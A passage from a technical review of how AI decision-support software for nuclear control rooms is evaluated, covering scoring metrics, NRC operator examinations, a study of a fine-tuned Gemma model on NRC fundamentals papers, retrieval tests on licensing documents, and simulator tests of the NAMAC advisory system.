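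For a knowledge-based event, a tester can ask whether the decision protected the plant's safety functions, such as cooling the core. The NRC's examiners do something like this. A task can count as critical because it directly restores a safety function, and the examiners can add a critical task after the scenario if an applicant's own actions created a new danger. This test doesn't show which of several safe responses was best.

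Experts can judge those cases, but they often disagree, and the raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two experts each approve 80 percent of the decisions they review and agree on 74 out of 100. If they had approved at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

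which here is (0.74 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.19. That is too low to treat the panel's verdict as the truth. Experts who know how the event ended are also prone to outcome bias, so they should see only what the crew could see at the time. They should not know whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Automated scoring is cheaper than a panel. Boring, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe both in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (2026), a framework for choosing tests of language models in nuclear work. One automated method compares the meaning of different answers, which would be risky for control-room advice. In the Salem example, "the reactor will trip automatically" and "the reactor will not trip automatically" differ by only one word, so the wrong answer could get a high similarity score.

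A simulation can compare more actions than a panel could discuss, and it can quantify the differences between them. However, errors in its model affect the results, and it can't find an action that nobody included in the search. It also judges the crew unfairly if it uses information they didn't have. For example, at a 40 percent chance of pump failure, reducing power was the better choice, with an expected loss of 36 units compared with 40, even though the sensor turned out to be faulty.

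The most defensible approach combines these standards. Safety limits and binding procedure steps determine which actions the software may choose. A simulation then ranks those actions across every fault that fits the evidence available at the time, and experts review the cases where the simulation's accuracy is doubtful or no procedure applies. Outcomes over many runs are still useful for checking the simulation.

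### Accuracy and calibration

Diagnostic accuracy is the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of cases. It depends heavily on how common each fault is. For example, if a pump seems to be losing pressure in 100 events, the pump might be failing in 20 and the sensor faulty in 80. Software that always diagnoses a faulty sensor would be 80 percent accurate but would never detect a failing pump. A tester should therefore report the accuracy for each fault separately, which here is 100 percent for sensors and zero for pumps.

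Software that states a probability needs another measure. The usual one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the software's probability that the pump is failing in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the pump is failing and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and software that always outputs 50 percent scores 0.25.

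Three hypothetical programs illustrate what the score measures. Program A assigns a 60 percent probability of pump failure to all 100 events, and program B assigns 20 percent to all of them. Program C assigns 80 percent to 20 events, 16 of which are pump failures, and 5 percent to the other 80, four of which are pump failures. The last column uses the costs from the pump example, where reducing power is the better choice when the probability exceeds about 35 percent.

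| Program | Brier score | Recommended action | Average cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | Reduce power every time | 33 |
| B | 0.16 | Continue every time | 20 |
| C | 0.07 | Reduce power in 20 events, continue in 80 | 12.4 |

Program A is badly calibrated, because its stated probabilities do not match how often pumps actually fail. Programs B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only C can tell one event from another. The Brier score mixes these two qualities. To isolate calibration, a tester groups the cases by stated probability and compares each group with what happened:

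calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²,

where group k contains nₖ cases, pₖ is the stated probability and fₖ is the fraction in which the pump was failing. The error is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 for program A and zero for the other two. A low calibration error alone would not reveal that program B is useless for diagnosis.

### Time, regret and abstention

A correct decision can come too late. The time margin is

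M = time available − time taken.

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which the action would still work. The time taken must include the software's calculation, the operator's reading and checking, and the action itself. The earlier handover example had 40 seconds of steps and a 40-second limit, so its margin was zero. The tester should report the smallest margin and the share of margins below zero, because an average can hide late decisions. For example, margins of 60, 60 and −10 seconds have a mean of about 37 seconds, although one of the three responses came too late.

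Regret measures how much worse the chosen action was than the best one available:

R = C(chosen action) − C(best permitted action),

where C is the expected cost on the evidence available at the time. In the case with a 40 percent chance of pump failure, reducing power has zero regret and continuing has a regret of 4. Because the comparison covers only permitted actions, a shutdown that the operating limits require has zero regret, whatever it costs.

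Sometimes the best response is to abstain, which means giving no recommendation and telling the crew why. Abstention is justified if the event lies outside the conditions for which engineers have tested the software, or if the evidence cannot settle the choice and the crew has time to find out more. In the pump example, with the two explanations equally likely, recommending a power reduction without mentioning the technician's check would have been poor advice if the pump could safely wait. The basic measure is

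justified abstention rate = justified abstentions / all abstentions.

The tester should report the justified abstention rate alongside the share of cases requiring abstention in which the software abstained, because software can score 100 percent on the first measure by abstaining once, in an obvious case, and guessing in all the others. If it abstains 20 times, 15 of them justifiably, and should have abstained in 30 cases, its justified abstention rate is 75 percent, but it abstained in only half of the cases it should have left to the crew. The tester should also report how often the software gave advice, since software that always abstains never gives wrong advice. An abstention that comes too late for the crew to act should count as a failure.

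The NRC's examiners make similar allowances for people. They expect applicants to pause while they work out what the plant is doing, and they do not treat a controlled power reduction as a significant error if it was a cautious response to an event.

### Why limit violations need their own count

Regret is a valid measure only for permitted actions. Disabling the automatic trip on the failing pump scores 10 units and the best permitted action scores 45, so disabling the trip would have a regret of −35, lower than the 0 of a perfect choice. Over 100 decisions, software that chose perfectly 99 times and disabled the trip once would have an average regret of −0.35 and would rank above software that made no mistakes.

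Accuracy has the same weakness in a milder form. If one decision in 200 is wrong, accuracy is 99.5 percent whether the error disabled a trip or reduced power unnecessarily. Adding a large penalty for violations would not reliably fix the score, just as adding an accident cost did not reliably fix the ranking of actions. Enough small savings elsewhere could still offset a violation, and the limit exists to rule out that trade.

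Violations should therefore appear as a count, next to the number of situations in which the software had an opportunity to commit one. The pass rule, which for safety limits would normally be zero violations, should be fixed before the test. A recommendation to break a limit should count even if the crew refuses it, because the next crew may not. (How many tests without a violation would make such a count convincing is a matter of statistics.)

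### How examiners judge human operators

The NRC's operator examination already uses average scores, but a high average cannot make up for certain failures. The examination includes a written test and an operating test, which has a plant walkthrough and simulator scenarios that usually run for 60 to 90 minutes each. Federal rules (eCFR, *§ 55.40 Implementation*) require the NRC to use its published examination standards.

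Each scenario contains critical tasks, actions that matter to the safety of the plant and the public. One of the NRC's examples is stopping a reactor coolant pump during a small loss of coolant, the decision that regulators left to crews after Three Mile Island. A critical task must have a cue for the crew to act, feedback on the effect of their action, a way to succeed, and a measurable standard. "If pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" lacks a measurable standard because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. Examiners have to add a point at which the task has failed.

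The examiners also rate reactor operators on four general competencies: diagnosing conditions, using procedures, operating controls and communicating. They rate senior operators on these four and two more, directing the crew and applying the plant's operating limits. Each competency has three or four rating factors, and each factor starts at 3 points. Examiners deduct 1 point for an ordinary error, 2 for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic trip, and 3 for failing a critical task. They deduct less for communication errors. They then weight the factor scores and add them up, and each competency normally has to score above 1.8.

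A reactor operator who misdiagnoses an event, fails a critical task as a result and makes no other errors would still pass on diagnosis. The three diagnosis factors have weights of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the operator scores 0 on the second and 3 on the others, for a total of 0.33 × 3 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.33 × 3 = 1.98. One ordinary error in another diagnosis factor would lower the total to 1.65, a fail. A high communication score could not offset that, because examiners do not average across competencies. An applicant who fails a second critical task fails regardless of the scores, a rule that NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) lists as new. Examiners may also recommend failing an applicant for a single error with serious safety consequences.

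Allowing one failed critical task is more reasonable for a person than for software. The applicant will work in a crew whose other members may catch the mistake, and will receive further training. Software can repeat the same error on every shift at every plant that installs it. Critical tasks work well for testing software, since they concern what happens to the plant. Follow-up questions work less well because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation.

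Serious failures are rare in these tests. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) counted 11 critical and 27 significant errors in 75 operating tests over two years, and a single test can cover several applicants. But NRC staff examined 14 tests in detail and found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. In one, the crew could not finish the relevant procedure step without completing the task. In the other, failure depended on reactor instabilities that the simulator might not have modelled. Three of the 14 tests used time limits with no documented basis, some justified only by an agreement between managers.

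According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024), the examination works well overall despite these lapses. They are easy to repeat when testing software. A developer who reports that a program completed every critical task should also show, for each one, a plausible wrong decision that would have failed it.

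The licensing rules are under revision. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) gave April 2026 as the expected proposal date, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) listed 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

### What researchers measure in crews

Researchers who compare control rooms or levels of automation want to know why a crew did well or badly, so they need finer measures than an examination that decides whether one person qualifies. Much of this work comes from Halden, where Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs a research simulator called HAMMLAB. According to IFE, experts there rate crews during scenarios, and the laboratory can record eye movements and electrical activity in the brain and heart.

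Plant performance covers what happened to the reactor, such as how long the water level stayed outside its range, while expert ratings cover how the crew worked. IFE's *SCORE, Operator and crew performance evaluation* (2022) describes software that makes such ratings more consistent by breaking a scenario into events and items, each with written criteria. The program records the time of every rating, so a researcher can match the rating to the state of the plant. Evaluators have used the method to validate real control rooms, including the one at the Oskarshamn 2 reactor in Sweden in 2015.

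Situation awareness is how well operators perceive the state of the plant, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. Researchers commonly measure it by pausing the simulator and asking operators questions, such as whether the pressure is rising or falling. Measuring it matters for decision-support systems because a crew can follow good advice without understanding it. Such a crew will score well on plant performance until the software fails and they have to take over.

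Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator. People often rate it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers aspects such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. A single rating for an hour's work can miss a short burst of overload. Braarud, in *Dynamic estimation of operator cognitive workload*, contrasts a single rating after the scenario, which has low precision, with ratings that operators give every two minutes. The study with the simulated coolant leak also took repeated measurements of eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland.

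Workload may rise well before performance falls, because skilled operators compensate by working harder. Two crews with identical results can therefore have very different amounts of capacity left for the next problem. Operators' own ratings can also miss this. In the experiments by Watkins and colleagues, physiological measurements detected effects of automation and task type that the operators' ratings did not always show.

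These measures help explain errors, for instance by showing whether operators accepted bad advice because they misunderstood the plant or because they had no time to check. They cannot replace a measure of decision quality, because a calm, well-informed crew may still choose the wrong action.

### An example with 200 decisions

In a hypothetical test of the software and crew together, a decision-support system gives advice in 200 cases. The testers have agreed beforehand what counts as a right decision, and the advice is right in 180 cases and wrong in 20. The operators see the advice and either accept it or make their own decision.

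| | Accepted | Rejected, then decided correctly | Rejected, then decided wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 171 | 5 | 4 | 180 |
| Advice wrong | 8 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 179 | 14 | 7 | 200 |

The operators and the software together are right in 171 + 5 + 9 = 185 cases, or 92.5 percent. The software alone would be right in 90 percent. Assume that operators working alone would be right in 88 percent, which a real study would have to test on the same cases. The combination then does better than either alone. The operators corrected wrong advice in nine cases and made wrong decisions despite right advice in four, a net gain of five over the software alone.

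The result is still well short of what the combination could achieve. If the operators and the software made their errors independently, both would be wrong in only about 2.4 of the 200 cases, but the final decision here is wrong in 15. Even when one of the two answers is right, the operators have to recognize which one to trust.

In eight of those 15 errors, the operators accepted wrong advice. These eight are 4 percent of all decisions but 40 percent of the 20 cases in which the software was wrong. The 40 percent figure is how often the operators failed to catch the software's errors, which matters to a plant that relies on them as a check.

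The combined score can improve even as operators catch a smaller share of the wrong advice. Suppose a new version of the software is right in 190 of 200 cases, and the operators come to trust it. They accept all 190 right recommendations and eight of the ten wrong ones, and correct the other two. The combined score rises to 192 out of 200, or 96 percent, but the share of wrong advice that the operators catch falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. The number of accepted errors has not changed. Anyone who saw only the combined score would conclude that the new version had made the control room safer in every respect.

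The software's advice caused any of the eight errors that the operators would have avoided without it. At their assumed success rate of 88 percent, the operators would have got about seven of the eight cases right. But cases that mislead software may also be hard for people, so the true number could be much lower. The only way to find out is to compare these operators with crews who face the same cases without advice.

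Finally, the eight accepted errors may differ greatly in their consequences. Seven might be unnecessary power reductions, and the eighth might leave the coolant pumps running during a leak. A test report should describe each error individually, with the evidence on the display, the time the operators had to check it, and any limit the decision would have broken.

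## Written examinations of language models

A written examination is the easiest way to test a language model. It can show whether the model knows the physics and engineering behind an operator's decisions, but not how the model would behave during an event. Until 2021, the NRC tested trainee operators on this knowledge with a standard examination, the Generic Fundamentals Examination, as one part of licensing. It had 50 four-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, with separate versions for pressurized and boiling water reactors. The NRC now includes a few fundamentals questions in each plant's own written examination instead.

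Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave fourteen of these papers to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that can also read images and has 31 billion weights, or adjustable numbers. They used every paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each type of reactor. The public copies lack three questions, which left 697 to score. The researchers scored each paper separately against the NRC's pass mark of 80 percent, without rounding scores up. Gemma therefore needed 40 correct answers on each paper, including the three that had only 49 questions.

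They chose Gemma because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Plant owners are often not allowed to send plant documents to an outside company, and regulators may want to inspect the model, its training data and its reference documents together. The finished system ran on one workstation with no network connection.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Hwang and colleagues left Gemma's original weights unchanged and trained a small number of added ones. Their examples were 3,577 practice questions from the NRC's public question banks. For each question, they gave a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the correct answer and some reference passages, and had it write a step-by-step explanation. Gemma then learned to reproduce the explanations by minimizing

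L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X),

where X is the question and yₜ is the next word or part of a word in the explanation. The loss L is large when Gemma gives the correct next word a low probability.

Retrieval adds reference text to the model's prompt without changing its weights. For each question, a program searched seven volumes of US Department of Energy training handbooks and placed the four best-matching passages before the question. It ranked passages by the words they shared with the question and its answer options, giving more weight to rare words. The researchers divided the handbooks in two ways, into overlapping blocks of 1,000 characters and into sections that followed the headings. They also tried combining retrieval with fine-tuning by including retrieved passages in the fine-tuning examples.

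| Training | Retrieved passages | Correct answers | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.94% | 0 |
| None | Fixed blocks | 62.27% | 0 |
| None | Sections | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed blocks | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | Sections | 77.62% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Fixed blocks | 77.47% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Sections | 75.47% | 4 |

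Fine-tuning alone made the largest difference, adding almost 24 percentage points. Retrieval with fixed blocks added about 10 points to the unmodified model's score and only 4 to the fine-tuned model's. The two methods probably supply some of the same knowledge. The smaller differences in the table are less certain because the researchers trained each fine-tuned version only once, and a second run might have shifted the scores by two or three points.

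The gain was confined to text-only questions, of which the best configuration answered 83 percent correctly, up from 47 percent for the unmodified model. On the 136 questions with a figure, such as a piping diagram, it scored 68 percent, slightly below the unmodified model's 71 percent. The unmodified model's much lower score on text-only questions is odd. The two groups of questions cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. Gemma may also have already known more than its 51.94 percent score indicates, with fine-tuning partly teaching it how to work through this kind of question.

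### Eight passes out of fourteen

The best configuration answered 556 of the 697 questions correctly, two short of 80 percent, which is the pass mark. Its eight passes out of 14 are consistent with that score. A candidate with an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would pass a 50-question paper only 58 percent of the time, and would pass about eight of these 14. A model has to be well above the pass mark to pass reliably. A candidate with a 90 percent chance on each question would pass 99 percent of the time.

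The number of passes also exaggerates small differences near the pass mark. A candidate who averages 75 percent would pass about a quarter of the papers, and one who averages 85 percent would pass almost nine in ten. The configuration with fine-tuning but no retrieval passed half as many papers as the best configuration, but answered only 29 fewer questions correctly. Five of the best configuration's fourteen results would each have changed with one different answer. One more correct answer on each of two papers would have raised its passes to ten, and one fewer on each of three others would have lowered them to five.

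Hwang and colleagues argue for counting passes because a human candidate passes or fails a particular paper. They point out that Gemma had a higher pooled score on the pressurized water reactor papers, 80.23 percent to 79.31, but passed more of the boiling water reactor papers, five to three. This shows that averages can mislead, but it is weak evidence about which type of reactor Gemma understands better. Gemma failed two of the pressurized water papers by one question each, and a single score of 68 percent, on the 2015 paper, pulled down the boiling water average.

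The results on that 2015 exam may be more informative than the comparison. The unmodified model did nearly as well on it as on other boiling water reactor exams, but the best configuration scored 11 points below its own average. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered the exam's subjects poorly. The exam had only 50 questions, so chance could account for much of the drop. But if the researchers are right, fine-tuning can leave a gap in the model's knowledge that an operator could not detect from its average score or its answers.

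### Whether the model had seen the questions

The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from its question banks, adapted five from bank questions and wrote five new ones. To keep the test questions out of the training set, Hwang and colleagues deleted 711 bank questions whose wording matched a question on one of the exams. The bank questions that the NRC had adapted stayed in the training set because their wording differed from the exam versions.

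To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers measured how closely the 124 scored questions with no exact match in the banks resembled the training questions, and removed the 93 closest. The best configuration got 79.80 percent of the remaining 604 scored questions right and passed nine papers instead of eight, so the adapted questions do not seem to have inflated the result. However, the check covered only those 124 questions. For the other 573, the researchers had deleted exact copies from the training set, but a bank question that asked the same thing with different numbers could have remained. Comparing all 697 with the training set would be a stronger check.

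Gemma may also have been trained on the questions before the study, since the question banks and past papers are on the NRC's public website and developers train language models on large amounts of web text. The unmodified model's low score suggests that it had not memorized the answers, although fine-tuning can make it easier for a model to recall material it has partly memorized. The study did not test for this earlier exposure. The simplest remedy would be to use new, unpublished questions.

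The test was harder for Gemma than for people in one respect. Human candidates could study the whole question bank, including the questions that later appeared on their examination, while the researchers had removed those questions from Gemma's training set. The NRC found that 625 applicants in 2022 and 2023 averaged 87.5 percent on the fundamentals questions in their plants' examinations. This is a rough benchmark, because those were different questions and there were usually only six or seven per examination, but it suggests that the best version of Gemma still knew less than a typical applicant.

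### Larger models

Hwang and colleagues deliberately excluded the large commercial models that run only on their developers' servers, so their results do not show the limit of current AI. They note that one such model, GPT-4, had passed the US medical licensing and bar examinations years earlier without specialist training. Larger current models may therefore do considerably better than Gemma on the reactor examinations, but measuring the difference would require testing them on the same questions.

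In *Nuclear Compliance*, Hwang and Lee compared three commercial models on 220 questions about International Atomic Energy Agency safety criteria, letting each model retrieve passages from the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall median and cited the source most accurately, Gemini 3.0 Pro's answers were closest in meaning to the reference answers, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest median. Gemini 3.0 Pro had also written the questions, which may have helped it. The ranking does not show whether any of the three would be good enough to use in a plant.

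*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader set of about 1,240 questions with true-or-false, numerical and written answers. The models tested generally did well on factual questions but much worse on calculations and concepts. This difference matters because operators have to work out how a falling flow or a changing boron concentration will affect the reactor. Public tests of this kind may become more common. Latitude Media reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the startup Atomic Canyon plan to publish benchmarks for software that helps design and operate nuclear plants.

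### What the fundamentals papers leave out

Even a perfect score would show only part of the knowledge an operator needs. The papers do not cover a plant's own rules, its emergency operating procedures or its technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits and says what the crew must do when equipment is out of service. In the Salem example, a model could not infer the 39 percent condition from how a coolant pump works.

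General knowledge can even be wrong for a particular plant. The NRC's reviewers describe a plant that reused a question from the old fundamentals bank in its own examination. The question was what a control-room display would show if the circuit of a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, was broken. The expected answer was correct for the simple circuit in the training guide, but the plant's thermocouples used a more complex circuit and responded differently. A model trained on the bank could learn the textbook answer and give an operator at that plant the wrong explanation for a failed reading.

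The format also makes the task easier. Each question states the relevant facts and lists four answers, one of them correct, whereas in a control room someone first has to notice the problem and decide which readings matter. A wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so the examination rewards guessing, but a decision-support system should sometimes abstain. The score did not depend on the model's reasoning or confidence. The model's answers also did not affect what came next, as they would in a closed-loop test.

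### Tests on licensing documents

A decision-support system would also have to find the right rule in thousands of pages of plant documents. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues studied this at Idaho National Laboratory in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025). Their tests concern paperwork because they wanted models to help plant owners apply for permission to raise a reactor's power, but many of the problems would be the same in a control room.

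In one test, researchers asked for the design pressure of the containment, the building around the reactor, at six plants. The correct figures come from the plants' safety analysis reports. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini-high each got two of the six right. A version of o3-mini-high that could search documents got all six. But when the researchers added "in psig", the usual unit of pressure, to the question about the Braidwood plant, the answer was wrong. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models have replaced these. But testers should ask the same question in several ways, because operators will word it differently. The searching models also took about eight minutes per question, which is too long for many decisions during an event.

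A larger test used 450 questions that a language model generated from the Farley plant's application for a power increase. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 by how close it came to the original fact. The laboratory's AiVA system, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 58.7 without retrieval, and two smaller models scored lower. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct answers. Retrieval lowered AiVA's average to 52.7 with one search method and 46.3 with another, but raised the weakest model's score. Searching seven handbooks written for operator training, as Gemma's system did, is probably much easier than searching a plant's own documents.

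Mapes and colleagues also tested a small model, Phi-3, with questions worded to expose different retrieval failures. In one case, the search found nothing relevant and the model answered from memory, despite instructions to admit when it was unsure. In another, it gave the correct pressure but cited a table that did not contain it, repeating a mistake in the source document. It also expanded MSLB, the abbreviation for a main steam-line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak", while correctly stating that the containment spray would lower the pressure. A grader who checked only the conclusion would have missed that error, which could mislead a crew about how serious the event was.

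Despite the study's title, very little of this testing required a model to apply a technical specification. The closest case was a graph of permitted operating conditions with a separate limit for each pressure. A small image-reading model answered that operation was acceptable below the line for 2,400 pounds per square inch, but its answer omitted that the limit changes with pressure. A more useful test would require the model to determine from a set of plant conditions whether they break a limit, what action the specification requires and how long the crew has to take it.

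### Looking inside a fine-tuned model

A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, so some researchers want to inspect the model itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) tried this with Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model than the one that took the NRC exams. He fine-tuned it on questions and answers about boiling water reactors, then looked for the neurons, or small computing units, whose activity had changed most. He chose six in one of the last layers and set their output to zero.

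Lee scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant, but more than 90 percent of the improvement remained, so most of what the model had learned must lie outside these neurons. Lee also did not silence six randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much more these six matter than others.

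BLEU is also a poor measure of nuclear knowledge. Like the automated comparison of meanings discussed earlier, it can give a high score to an answer that a single "not" makes wrong, and Lee acknowledges that it does not capture factual accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from style, since fine-tuning cut the average answer from 71 words to 23. When Lee silenced one neuron, the model gave a nonsensical answer about switching to severe accident guidelines, so he suggests that this neuron handles the logic of procedures. His interpretation is interesting but rests on very few answers. Before a plant could use the activity of such neurons to monitor its software, researchers would have to show that it predicts wrong advice on questions the model has not seen.

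## Simulator tests without human operators

A closed-loop test shows how software handles the effects of its own decisions, which a written examination does not, and a computer can run thousands of such tests without a crew. The most detailed early example is NAMAC, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, which a team led by North Carolina State University designed to advise the operators of advanced reactors. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a first version on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small reactor in Idaho that ran from the 1960s until 1994.

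Two pumps drove liquid sodium through that reactor's core to cool it. If the flow became abnormal, the emergency procedure required the crew to try to restore normal conditions and to shut the reactor down if they could not. When one pump failed, NAMAC had to decide when to start speeding up the other and by how much.

### How NAMAC reaches a recommendation

NAMAC follows the usual chain from measurement to command and includes two digital twins, both neural networks that the researchers trained on simulated pump failures. The diagnosis twin uses sodium temperatures from three places in the reactor to estimate the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel, which is hard to measure directly. The prediction twin uses that estimate, its rate of change and a proposed pump action to predict the highest temperature the fuel will reach over about 200 seconds.

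The twin's "diagnosis" is an estimate of a hidden temperature, whereas in a control room the word means working out what has gone wrong. The researchers considered only one kind of fault and assumed that the software had information about it as soon as it began. They therefore did not test whether NAMAC could determine that a pump was really failing, which a crew would have to establish first.

A third component lists the available actions, each a combination of a pump speed and a fuel temperature at which the pump starts to speed up. The first version of NAMAC ranked them by safety margin:

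S = T(limit) − T(max),

where T(limit) is 685°C and T(max) is the highest fuel temperature that the prediction twin expects. NAMAC recommends the action with the largest margin. If no action has a positive margin, it recommends a shutdown.

Once the action is under way, a discrepancy checker compares the fuel temperature with the prediction and calls for a shutdown if the gap is too large. In the first version, the checker had no measured fuel temperature and relied on the diagnosis twin's estimate. If both twins had learned the same error from the same simulator, their outputs would have matched and the checker would have missed it. The second version also compared predicted core power with measured power, which gave the checker some independent evidence.

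### The first pump failure

The researchers trained the first version of NAMAC on 1,024 simulated events. In all of them, one pump slowed to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, and only the response of the other pump varied. They then tested NAMAC on the same failure. Ten seconds into the failure, they paused the simulator and passed the readings to NAMAC, which recommended immediately running the second pump at its maximum speed, 150 percent of normal.

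NAMAC's recommendation kept the simulated fuel below its temperature limit. The fuel peaked at 655.5°C, compared with the 664.1°C NAMAC had predicted. Without any action, the fuel reached 698.8°C about 54 seconds after the fault began.

However, a simple rule to run the other pump at full speed whenever one fails would have given the same advice. More flow cools the fuel, and this version of NAMAC ranked actions by temperature alone, so the largest and earliest increase in pump speed ranked highest. Lin and colleagues did not compare NAMAC with such a rule.

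Their accuracy requirement was also too loose. They allowed the twins an error of 5 percent of the fuel temperature, or about 30°C, but the predicted margin was only 20.9°C, so a prediction could have met the requirement while the real fuel exceeded its limit. A percentage of a Celsius temperature is an odd measure of error in any case. It would have been more relevant to compare the error with the difference between the normal fuel temperature and the limit, about 80°C.

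The simulator was paused while NAMAC calculated, so the calculation took no simulated time, and the advice took effect without anyone having to read it. If an operator had needed 30 seconds to read, check and act on the advice, the second pump would have begun to speed up 40 seconds after the fault, shortly before the fuel temperature would have peaked without intervention. The test does not show whether the advice would still have worked after that delay.

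### Faults outside the training range

The researchers also tested NAMAC on pump failures that were faster or slower than the one in its training data. NAMAC correctly classified the outcomes as safe when the pump slowed at the same rate as in training. With slower failures, it sometimes made the cautious error of predicting that the fuel would exceed its temperature limit when it did not. With faster failures, it made a significant number of errors in the other direction, predicting safe temperatures when the fuel exceeded the limit. Lin and colleagues left the discrepancy checker out of this test. They expected it to catch such cases, but the results do not show how many it would have caught, or how soon.

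*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version. The team generated more than 12,000 simulated events and replaced the original networks with recurrent ones, which carry information forward from earlier readings. They compared the two designs on faults of different sizes, then added random noise to one temperature reading at a time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percent of the reading. The table gives the typical error of the diagnosis twin, calculated here as the square root of the published mean squared error.

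| Test of the diagnosis twin | Original network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Same size of fault as in training | 1.6°C | 1.4°C |
| 25 percent fault | 4.4°C | 2.2°C |
| 75 percent fault | 4.8°C | 1.2°C |
| Training faults, noise in the high-pressure inlet temperature | 6.7°C | 2.4°C |
| Training faults, noise in the low-pressure inlet temperature | 7.7°C | 5.8°C |
| Training faults, noise in the outlet temperature | 1.8°C | 13.9°C |

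The recurrent network handled unfamiliar faults much better. But its typical error rose tenfold when the noise was in the outlet temperature. The noise was less than half a degree on a normal reading of 443°C, which is small for an industrial thermometer. The network had learned to rely on how fast the reading changes, and noise makes a steady temperature appear to jump up and down.

Lin and colleagues concluded that the recurrent network was more robust and chose it for NAMAC. It was more robust for the two inlet temperatures but clearly not for the outlet temperature. Averaging successive readings might remove much of the problem but would add some delay, and the team reports that a version with four inputs handled noise and drift well in separate work. Still, a test with perfect sensors would not have revealed the weakness.

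When the researchers used an automatic search to find better settings for the prediction twin, its typical error in fuel temperature fell from 1.70 to 1.18°C on events from the database that had supplied its training data, but rose from 4.43 to 6.95°C on the database least like the training data. Lin (2022), in *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors*, reported a similar result after adding equations for heat flow in the fuel to the training. The error fell to 1.07°C on the familiar events and rose to 5.43°C on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who looked only at the familiar events would have chosen a twin that was worse at predicting a new kind of fault. Lin concluded that neither technique solved this problem and that the range of the training data seemed to matter more.

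### Forty-six pump failures

The second version also ranked actions differently, giving each one points for every second of the predicted event. The points depended on the fuel temperature, the change in core power and the change in the healthy pump's torque, or turning force. Each quantity earned 5 points in its best range, 1 in an acceptable range and −10 outside both, and all three had equal weight. In the main demonstration, NAMAC recommended raising the healthy pump's torque by only about 12 percent, starting 58 seconds after the fault, and predicted a peak fuel temperature of 608.7°C, barely above normal. This small increase was gentler on the pump than running it at full speed, as the first version had recommended.

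Like any ranking that weighs the penalty for breaking a safety limit against other penalties, the new score can favour an action that breaks the limit. Suppose action A lets the fuel exceed 685°C for 20 seconds but keeps the pump in its best range. Action B keeps the fuel in the acceptable range for those 20 seconds, but moves the pump from its best range to the acceptable one for 100 seconds. Action A loses 20 × 11 = 220 points on temperature and action B loses 100 × 4 = 400 on torque, so the score favours action A. The points were only for demonstration, and the team describes them as arbitrary.

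The team then simulated 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. On average, NAMAC's predictions of fuel temperature and core power met the accuracy requirement in 96 percent of cases. The errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque and when the torque fell by more than 5 percent per second. NAMAC's estimates of its own scores met the requirement in only 67 percent of cases.

Part of that shortfall came from the sharp boundaries between the scoring ranges, where a tiny error in predicted power can change the score from 1 point to −10. When the researchers widened the ranges for core power, the average error in the power score fell from 1.07 to 0.004, although the predictions were no better.

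Neither percentage shows whether NAMAC chose the best action. That would require measuring regret, the gap between the chosen action and the best one available. In the main demonstration, NAMAC kept 245 of 300 possible actions. The researchers could have run all 245 in the full simulator and compared the results with NAMAC's choice, and done the same for each of the 46 failures. One of the main advantages of a simulator is that it can replay the same event with different actions, which is impossible with a real event.

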